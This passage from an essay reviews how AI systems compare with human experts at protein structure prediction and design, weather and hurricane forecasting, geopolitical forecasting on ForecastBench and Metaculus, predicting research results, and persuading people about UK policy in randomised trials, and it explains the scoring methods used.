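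The 2026 contest, CASP17, focused on the weak spots. It also made complexes harder by at first withholding the number of copies of each chain, so competitors had to predict that too. The results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including those for single proteins and immune complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the most promising structure. The rankings only compare entries with each other, so we can't tell from them whether predictions of immune complexes are now close to experiment.

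Nearly every serious competitor now builds on AI, so the contest no longer has an expert group working without it, and its results are of little use for comparing people with machines. Measuring how far the 2026 programs exceed such experts means comparing them with experts from 2018 or 2020, who worked on different targets.

### Recall, and proteins that did not exist before

General-purpose language models can now also predict protein structures, and their results show why it matters that a predictor hasn't seen the answers. Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* discusses a benchmark in which they beat the best automatic methods of the early CASP contests under the same conditions. But the answers to those contests have been public for decades and may well be in the training data. Ouyang tested Anthropic's model Mythos with stricter controls and concluded that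 it mostly remembered structures. In *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026), coding agents did reasonably well when they could consult databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they couldn't. They were also barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts.

A model can't look up a protein that has never existed. A protein designer starts with a target, such as a molecule on the surface of a cancer cell, and looks for a sequence that will fold into a shape that sticks to it. A laboratory then makes the protein and measures whether it binds. In November 2026 OpenAI published such a test in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. Proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2 showed evidence of binding to all five targets, although specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. About 11% of the designs bound,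 according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

Experiments showed which designs worked, but there was no human baseline. Whether a success rate of 11% is good depends on how difficult the target is. A fair comparison would give a leading design laboratory the same five targets, the same specialised models and the same number of attempts, and then have technicians test both sets of proteins without knowing who designed which. It should also measure how tightly the proteins bind, since a drug usually has to bind firmly and a count of successes doesn't show that.

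### How meteorologists score a forecast

Most weather forecasts begin with an *analysis*, an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere that combines millions of observations with the previous forecast. A physics-based model then divides the atmosphere into a grid and computes how air, heat and moisture will move from cell to cell. When the day arrives, meteorologists compare the forecast with weather stations or with a new analysis. If f is the forecast and o the observation, the usual score over n cases is the root-mean-square error:

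RMSE = √( Σ(f − o)² / n )

Errors of 1, 1 and 4 degrees give √(18/3), or about 2.4 degrees, so one large error counts for more than several small ones.

A single number doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Weather centres therefore run an *ensemble*, perhaps 50 forecasts with slightly different starting points, and treat the spread as a set of probabilities. The standard score for these is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

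CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be x or lower. H(x) is 1 if the observed temperature was x or lower and 0 otherwise. For each x, the squared difference between F(x) and H(x) is the Brier score for the question "Will it be x degrees or colder?" The CRPS adds up these scores over every possible x, and a lower total means a better forecast.

Suppose one forecaster gives 18 and 22 degrees an equal chance, and another simply says 20. If the temperature is 22, F(x) differs from H(x) by 0.5 over a range of 4 degrees, so the first forecaster scores 0.25 × 4 = 1. The second is wrong by 2 degrees and scores 2. If the temperature is 20, the first still scores 1 and the second scores 0. As with the Brier score, forecasters do best on average by reporting honest probabilities.

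### AI models in the weather centres

An AI weather model contains no equations of physics. Google DeepMind's GraphCast learnt from data covering 1979 onwards in ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather. It takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart, predicts the state six hours later, and then uses its own output as the next input. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that the model beat the best physics-based single forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. Later models also produce ensembles of forecasts. DeepMind's current cyclone model produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip.

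The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physics-based model is widely regarded as the best in the world, made its own AI ensemble operational in 2025. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in late June 2025. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that in 2026 the Hurricane Center added DeepMind's model to some of its *consensus aids*, which combine several models into one forecast.

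Most AI weather models still rely on physics-based systems, both for the analysis they start from and for the reconstruction of past weather they were trained on. An AI model that beats ECMWF's model has beaten another machine, although one that embodies decades of human expertise. Meteorologists can compare machines with people only where people issue their own forecasts, as they do for hurricanes.

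### Hurricane specialists and DeepMind's model

Specialists at the National Hurricane Center issue an official forecast of each storm's track and intensity (its maximum sustained wind). They look at many models and at live data from aircraft and satellites, and judge which to trust. The centre scores its own forecasts and the models' in the same way, by the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions and by the error in wind speed.

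Michael Lowry, a meteorologist who has worked with the centre, published such a comparison in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), using data from James Franklin, a former branch chief there. Through 6 September 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were more accurate than the official forecasts and those of every other publicly available model. Lowry puts DeepMind's error at up to 30% below that of the official forecasts at five days. A 30% reduction would mean an average error of 140 nautical miles if the official average were 200. DeepMind's forecasts were also more accurate than the official ones at most lead times in 2025.

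DeepMind's intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the official forecast. The most accurate intensity forecasts of 2026 came from HCCA, a consensus aid that gives more weight to models that have been doing well and corrects their biases as the season goes on. Some of the remaining error comes from the observations. Nobody can measure the wind everywhere in a hurricane, so the "observed" intensity, meaning the strongest wind, is an estimate that may be wrong by several knots.

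Comparing only track errors is somewhat unfair to the specialists, because accuracy isn't their only aim. They had access to DeepMind's forecast and could have lowered their average error by copying it. But model forecasts can shift back and forth every six or twelve hours, and county officials who order an evacuation in the morning don't want to cancel it in the afternoon. Lowry explains that the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had much smaller track errors than the official ones, but at first they jumped around far more.

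For that reason, the official forecast may understate how accurate the specialists could be if they tried only to minimise error. The centre could test this by asking them to make a second, private forecast that aims only for accuracy, preferably with one group that can see the AI models' forecasts and one that can't.

Two seasons also provide less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because forecasts for the same storm tend to have similar errors. Still, a lead that appears in two successive years and in several ocean basins is unlikely to be luck.

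*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in August, tested DeepMind's model against other models on storms from 2023 and 2024. On average, the model's three-day forecasts of track and intensity were as good as the others' two-day forecasts. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) equates this to about a decade of normal progress. The storms were already over, so the test was blind only in that the developers had kept them out of the training data. The results from the 2025 and 2026 seasons are therefore stronger evidence, even though the *Nature* paper's co-authors include hurricane centre staff and a James Franklin, which is also the name of Lowry's source.

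DeepMind's model predicts hurricane intensity well using data on a grid of 28 by 28 kilometres, about 100 times coarser than that of the specialised physics models. This puzzled meteorologists, who had assumed that predicting intensity requires a very fine grid, because the processes that drive it happen near the core. The model's developers say they don't fully understand why it does so well.

Other AI models have not done as well. ECMWF's model predicted storm tracks about as well as DeepMind's in 2025 but greatly underestimated how strong storms would get. According to Lowry, its intensity forecasts were worse than the historical average. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes a second program that learns the model's typical errors and corrects for them. In tests on 2025 storms, it cut the intensity error to about a third of its previous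 size.

Specialists still have an advantage in how they use the models. Dan Brown, who heads the centre's operations, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, and that people have to judge which of them best captures a given storm. He added that an algorithm doesn't use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. But specialists now need a good reason to overrule DeepMind's model, at least on a storm's track. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October 2026, older models first had Hurricane Isaias heading for Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly predicted the Florida Panhandle from the start.

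### Weather that breaks records

A model that has learnt only from past weather might fail when something unprecedented happens. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this with the weather of 2018 and 2020. They collected every case in which the temperature or wind at a grid point broke the record for that month set in the training years, 1979 to 2017. For 2020 alone they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can account for many of the heat records.

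Most of the AI models beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, on ordinary days, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking days at nearly all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme the heat and cold would be. Their errors grew the further a record exceeded the old one, as if something limited how extreme their predictions could be.

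Six months later, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argued that much of this came from the kind of forecast compared. Suppose the evidence leaves 30 and 40 degrees equally likely. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 35, so a model trained to minimise that error will predict 35 and miss a record of 40, even if it has learned the correct odds. HRES is a single simulation, so it can predict 40. The choice of days also matters, because a forecaster who always predicts 40 will look perfect if the test includes only the days that reached 40.

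Zhang and colleagues had anticipated the second problem, so they also tested the cases in which the *forecast* exceeded the old record, and HRES still did better. Averaging alone can't explain its lead either. On the days that reach 40, a forecast of 35 has a squared error of 25, while a simulation that predicts 30 or 40 at random has an average squared error of 50. HRES must have had another advantage on record days, either better information about them or a tendency to forecast too much heat.

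Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles with other ensembles, so that all the forecasts were probabilistic. They used land temperatures from 2022. Three days ahead, DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 had a Brier score for record heat 24% better than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 of the physics ensemble's forecasts, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. Statistical corrections like those weather services routinely apply improved the physics ensemble but didn't close the gap in the Brier score.

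The ranking depended partly on which temperature data the forecasts were scored against. Meteorologists have two standard reconstructions of past temperatures across the globe. One contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the other 795,818, and only 317,268 were in both. The AI models clearly won when scored against the second, but the results against the first were mixed. The team therefore turned to 5,778 weather stations, where WeatherNext 2 was 10% better at three days and 19% better at three and a half. All the models missed a larger share of the records at the stations than in the reconstructions, 50 to 52% for the AI ensembles and 62 to 63% for the physics ensemble.

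So the finding of Zhang and colleagues holds for the AI models they tested, but those models issue single forecasts, and newer ones have since surpassed them. The newest AI ensembles predict heat better than physics-based models do, even on record-hot days, at least in the one year examined. Nobody has shown the same for record cold, wind or rain, and there may be too few cases of the rarest events to show it.

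### The two-week limit

Meteorologists have traditionally believed that no forecast of day-to-day weather can be useful beyond about two weeks. If they are right, the limit applies to machines as well as people, because the atmosphere itself makes some forecast error unavoidable.

The figure goes back to a 1966 study led by Jule Charney, in which small errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. But a constant doubling time doesn't by itself set a limit on forecasts. If errors always doubled in five days, each halving of the error in the starting state would add five days to the forecast, and better instruments could extend it indefinitely.

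In 1969 Edward Lorenz supplied a reason to expect a real limit. Small swirls of air change faster than large ones, so an error in a small swirl grows quickly and soon spoils the larger swirls around it. Suppose observing the atmosphere in twice as much detail buys five days the first time. In a standard theory of turbulence, each further doubling of detail buys only about 63% as much time as the one before. The total gain from infinitely many doublings is then

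5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

Better instruments could not extend a forecast past that limit. This is the original "butterfly effect". Later studies with more realistic models moved the limit only a little, to between 15 and 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast to look for the limit of atmospheric predictability. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and calculated how to change the starting state to bring the forecast closer, repeating this many times. Such a calculation is very slow with physics-based models but takes a few hours with a neural network. The final changes were about as small as the usual uncertainty in an analysis.

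With these adjusted starting states, the error at ten days fell by 86% on average. In a smaller set of 61 cases, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. They were useful for 27.5 days by a common standard in meteorology, which requires a correlation of at least 0.6 between predicted and actual departures from the seasonal average.

Vonich and Hakim used the weather of the following weeks to choose the starting state, so these were not blind predictions. Their result shows at most that a good starting state exists, and nobody knows how to find it in advance. The adjustments might also have worked by cancelling GraphCast's mistakes. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. Its error fell by at most 21%, on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. Some of GraphCast's improvement therefore came from real information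 about the atmosphere, but probably not most of it.

In Vonich and Hakim's favour, the starting state had only 1.6% as many adjustable numbers as the month of weather it had to reproduce, which left little room to encode the answer in it. But weather at neighbouring places and times is strongly related, so a month of it is much easier to reproduce than one would expect from that percentage. GraphCast's grid is also too coarse to represent the small swirls in Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim suggest that these swirls may affect large-scale weather less than meteorologists thought. A defender of the two-week limit can reply that a model without small swirls is poorly suited to measuring their effect.

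In a November 2026 follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast's internal parameters to fit the weather that followed. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so the improvement doesn't reveal whether the original error came from the starting state or the model. Vonich and Hakim then adjusted both at once, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. The gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64% to 10%, which suggests that the accepted changes were closer to real corrections.

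A blind test could settle much of this. If someone finds such starting states using only the observations available on the day, and forecasts from them still show skill in the fourth week, the two-week limit is wrong. Until then, meteorologists don't know how much more forecasts can improve, even though they can measure each new model's progress almost daily.

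## Forecasts of human affairs and of research results

Researchers can score forecasts about people against records of what those people later did, and psychologists compared experts with formulas this way long before language models existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that predicted outcomes such as success in training, recovery from mental illness or a return to crime after parole. In each, professionals weighed the evidence in their heads, while a formula combined it by fixed rules. The formula did as well or better in all but one study.

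Some of these formulas are very simple. In 1965 Lewis Goldberg published a rule for telling psychotic from neurotic patients. It adds a patient's scores on three scales of a personality questionnaire and subtracts the scores on two others. The rule matched the hospital's diagnosis about 70% of the time, and none of 29 clinicians who studied the same questionnaires did as well. One advantage of a formula is that it treats identical cases identically, while a clinician's judgement may shift with mood or the last patient seen.

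*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47% of the studies and the clinicians in 6 to 16%, with the rest roughly tied. More experienced clinicians did not do noticeably better against the formulas.

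These were ordinary professionals, so the studies don't provide a best-human baseline. Meehl also described a case where a person should beat a formula. The formula might give a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg can make a better forecast, because the formula has no input for the injury. A language model can take the injury into account if it reads about it in the news.

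### How ForecastBench works

The usual human baseline for forecasting world events comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes how Tetlock collected experts' political and economic predictions, waited for the outcomes, and found the experts barely better than chance. Tetlock later identified a small group of people with real skill, the *superforecasters*. He is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench test.

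Each round is a blind test with 500 questions about events that haven't happened yet. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from public statistics. The other half are *market questions* from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives as examples from September 2025 a dataset question about whether riots in the Philippines would exceed their recent average and a market question about whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. For market questions, forecasters receive the probability implied by the market price ten days before their forecast is due.

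The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024. The newest AI systems have answered none of the same ones, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. Comparing plain Brier scores would favour whoever got the easier questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it takes the market's own error as the difficulty:

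adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compares the superforecasters with the market on the 57 market questions from their round that had resolved by August 2026. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173, where a negative number means better than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical fit estimates their difficulty from the errors of the systems that answered them. The fit links old questions to new ones through systems that took part in several rounds.

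The published index converts the result to a scale on which higher is better:

index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Someone who always says 50% scores 50, and someone who is always certain and always right scores 100.

### The July 2026 results

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and has several language models make forecasts, which another model combines.

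For Cassi's system, the test gave p = 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. No difference was detected in these comparisons, though a small one in either direction could exist. The institute called the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

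Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute considers these the better test of human-like skill, because they often require judgement about one-off events. Dataset questions suit machines, which can look up a lot of data and calculate how often similar things have happened. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 submissions were ahead of the superforecasters.

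The best AI system drew level with the superforecasters slightly earlier than predicted. Bastani and colleagues had extended the trend and estimated that parity would come in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. By the autumn, Harford reported index scores of 68.9 for the superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special preparation.

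### Old forecasts and lucky winners

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected within days. Its response, *Not So Fast*, points out that machines which keep improving are being compared with superforecasters' forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments have found that teams do better than individuals. Some of the "market" questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, look much like dataset questions.

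The institute had acknowledged that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Harford wrote that the institute was gathering more human forecasts. The difficulty adjustment has passed one check. Forecasters beat the market more easily on questions where the market is unsure, so a different mix of questions could have helped one side, but Dominus estimated the effect on the superforecasters' score at 0.0006, which is negligible.

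The adjustment has another weakness, which is harder to check. It compares the superforecasters with the markets of 2024 and the machines with the markets of 2026. If market prices have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because AI systems now trade in those markets, the comparison understates the machines' skill.

A second objection is that with enough entries, one will beat the superforecasters by luck. Several superforecasters raised this in a survey quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Suppose 20 systems are all slightly worse than the superforecasters, but each has a one-in-ten chance of ranking above them. If the systems' results were independent, the chance that at least one would rank above them would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Real systems answer many of the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, which makes a lucky win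 less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Live contests on Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a comparison that avoids both problems. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answer the same new questions as the bots. In its early 2026 tournament, the two groups had 99 questions in common, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it together, but the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so a bot couldn't make the team through luck on the shared ones.

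For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(b / h)

where b is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and h is the probability that the humans gave it. If the professionals said 80% and the bots 70%, the bots score −13.4. Zero is a tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages so far:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
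|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, for example 49% instead of 60%. By the summer of 2026 the difference was about 0.3%, far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Four individual professionals still ranked above every bot on a combined leaderboard that summer, down from nine of the ten in the spring.

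This is the best evidence for parity, because the human forecasts are new and the professionals worked together. It also weakens the objection that ForecastBench showed a tie only because it used old human forecasts.

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete individually on about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026 people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 20 August a bot led the summer cup by 661 points to 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares such standings to exhibition results. De Neufville works with Preseen, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions.

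### Comparisons with the market price

A forecaster who is told the market price can get a respectable score by repeating it. Dominus tested whether forecasters beat the market price, using 527 ForecastBench entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the market. None, including the superforecasters, was demonstrably better once Dominus corrected for running 527 tests.

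Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Their leads over the market, 0.0220 and 0.0173, would both be significant if each were tested alone. Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the baseline from the start. But Cassi's system got attention because it was leading the table, partly on the same questions, so it may have been singled out partly because of luck.

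The test was also harder than Dominus's summary suggests. The summary refers to the price that forecasters "were shown", which was ten days old. But the adjusted scores use the market price on the day the forecast was due, which was more accurate by 0.0076 on average. Only systems that could search the web, rather than relying on the question text, could have found the newer price.

Even so, many systems add little to the market price. ForecastBench's own simple models scored 51.5 on the index when they weren't given the price, barely better than always saying 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, less than the roughly 70.9 they would have earned by copying it. Forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its questions. People used the prices too. One superforecaster explained a forecast by writing that the market's 36% seemed about right.

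A forecasting system can improve on market prices when combined with them, even if it is less accurate on its own. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested a system built at the hedge fund Bridgewater on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. It was slightly less accurate than the prices, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the prices alone. The system must therefore have had some information that the prices did not fully reflect.

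Most of that test used past events, so the system might have found the answers while searching for background, for example in an article with an old date that had since been updated. The team built a procedure to detect such leaks and ran a smaller live test, in which the system was competitive with the market. The team also used *Platt scaling* to correct language models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%. If this correction raises the odds to the power of 1.5, a forecast of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes 8 to 1, or 89%.

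In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI relied heavily on market-based trackers and matched the market. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they were certain of a rate cut, which happened, while the market probability was in the low 90s in percentage terms. But the Fed makes only about eight scheduled decisions a year, and a correct forecast of 100% improves the Brier score on a question by less than 0.01 over a market forecast of 92%.

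### Trading profits

Astral Codex Ten mentions a founder whose AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and another who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Such stories are suggestive because a profit is hard to dispute and requires being right when the market price is wrong.

But we mostly hear from people who made a profit. With fair bets and no fees, a gambler who starts with $35 and stops at either $2 million or zero has a 35 in 2 million chance of reaching $2 million, or about 1 in 57,000. If a million people tried it, about 17 would succeed without any skill. The Kalshi trader may well be skilled, but to judge that we'd need the results of everyone who ran a similar system, including those who lost their money and never reported it.

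Profits also depend on abilities other than accuracy. A bot can search hundreds of small markets for pricing mistakes, while a person needs hours to examine one. The Kalshi founder didn't expect to repeat the feat because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits. A finance tournament on Metaculus, in which Preseen's bot beat every human entrant, is better evidence because everyone's score was recorded.

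### Predicting the results of research

Forecasters can also be tested on scientific experiments, which have definite results that even experts may not expect. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built BrainBench for *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. For each of 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023, they had specialists write a second version with the same background and methods but a different, plausible result. The task is to pick the real abstract in each pair.

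A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the researchers counted the version whose words were more probable overall as the model's answer. The models didn't have to explain their choices. They averaged 81.4% correct, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists and 50% for guessing. Answers from the people who rated themselves most expert on the topic in question were 66.2% correct.

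The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the papers. A model predicts memorised text much better than the wording alone would suggest, so they compared how well the models predicted each abstract with how well an ordinary file-compression program could shrink it. The models also did no better on papers from early in the year, which were more likely to have appeared online before training ended.

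Every false abstract had been edited, so a model might identify it from a sentence that fits its surroundings slightly badly. That would show skill at detecting edits rather than predicting experiments. The neuroscientists were also working from short summaries, often outside their own specialities. A leading laboratory with a week to read the literature would be a much stronger baseline.

In the 2025 paper *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues tested a system on real research ideas rather than edited texts. They gave it two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training, and asked which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs with known results and let it search for related papers. The 1,585 test pairs came from papers published after the underlying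 model's training data ended.

On the language-processing part of the test, the system chose correctly 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for a group of 25 experts. The experts did no better than chance, which makes them a low baseline but suggests that people find it very hard to guess which idea will work. The system reached 77% on the full test. General-purpose models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, performed at chance even with the same search tool, so the system's advantage came from its training on past results.

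The researchers tested whether superficial features, such as an idea's complexity, swayed the model's choice. They also had it judge unpublished ideas, and it was right 63.6% of the time. This is the best safeguard against leaked answers, since there was no paper to remember. The test can't cover proposals that nobody carries out, because scoring a choice requires experimental results.

### Have forecasters reached the limit?

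Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. Metaculus's professional forecasters are such a team, although many of their questions are about business or science. The best bots have caught up with them but not passed them, so the prediction has held so far.

A tie doesn't show that both sides have reached the irreducible error, and the one-point change between spring and summer 2026 is too uncertain to show whether the machines have stopped improving. A season of about 100 questions also measures skill imprecisely. If every event has a true probability of 80%, 99 questions give only about an even chance of detecting, by Brier score, that a forecaster who says 80% is better than people who say 64%.

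Other evidence suggests that forecasts could still improve. Combining the Bridgewater system's forecasts with market prices produced better forecasts than the prices alone, so the prices had not reflected all the available information. Machines can also find evidence that people rarely have time to look for. De Neufville describes Preseen's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitoring Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. It is unclear how much such reading improves the forecasts, since the best systems have so far only matched the best people.

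The best human forecasters were plainly far from the limit of forecasting accuracy on AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters underestimated its speed more than AI experts did. As an example, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cites a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. Events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, but most of the errors Todd lists are in the same direction. AI forecasters made the same kind of mistake, so replacing people with machines wouldn't have corrected it.

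If the machines keep improving at anything like the past year's rate, they should be clearly ahead of the professionals by the end of 2027. But De Neufville says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information, and a team that does so has more than the "simple automated tools" in the original prediction.

### Questions that resolve late or never

These results mostly concern events that resolve within months. For a longer-range question, Astral Codex Ten used two AI forecasters to estimate the probability that the rate of colds will halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because all three may have relied on the same evidence and made the same mistake. Nobody can score the forecasts until 2040, and even then one question will provide little evidence of forecasting skill.

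Decision-makers often need a *conditional* forecast, such as how likely a recession is if a certain party wins the next election. If the party loses, the question never resolves. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The institute is now preparing a new test.

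Even a conditional forecast that resolves may not show what the condition caused. Suppose voters turn to the opposition because the economy is already weak. Recessions will then be more common after opposition victories, even if the opposition's policies are harmless. To know the effect of the election result, someone would need to see the same country at the same moment with the other party in power.

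The institute is trying this in *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, so they can measure that decision's effects and score an AI's forecast of them. This can show whether a system tends to confuse causes with correlations, but not how well it would predict the effects of a real policy, because a government can try each decision only once.

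## Trials of persuasion and medical care

Researchers can try a persuader or a screening method on thousands of people and count the outcomes, whereas a government can try a policy only once. This lets researchers compare performers at tasks with no single correct answer. Nobody knows the best argument for a carbon tax, and different arguments probably work on different people. But if a thousand people talk to one persuader and a thousand similar people talk to another, researchers can see which group changed its mind more.

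### Skill measured by its effects

The comparison is fair only if the two groups were alike at the start. If people could choose whom to talk to, those who picked a machine might be younger or easier to convince. In a *randomised trial*, researchers assign people to a machine or a human by chance, which makes the groups similar on average in every respect, including traits nobody measured. Each person has two possible results, perhaps a shift of 12 points after talking to a machine and 7 after talking to a human, but researchers can observe only one of them. Because the groups are similar on average, the difference between their average results estimates the average difference between the two possible results.

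Luck still affects the estimate. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points and each group has n people, the standard error of the difference is

20 × √(2/n)

With 1,000 people in each group this is 0.9 points, so luck is very unlikely to produce a gap of 5 points. With 20 people in each group it is 6.3 points, so luck could easily produce the same gap.

A trial of this kind needs no answer key, but it measures only the effect the researchers chose to record. For example, it can show that a persuader changed many people's minds about a policy, but not whether the persuader was right.

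### Persuaders from crowd workers to world champions

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four randomised experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 typed conversations. They registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

In three of the experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy. The website then paired each of them with an AI or a human persuader, without disclosing which. After a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, they rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. The AI persuaders were models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information.

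The researchers went to unusual lengths to find good human persuaders. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 crowd workers and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which positions to argue, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. All these groups competed for a top prize of £1,000.

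| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could easily be due to chance.

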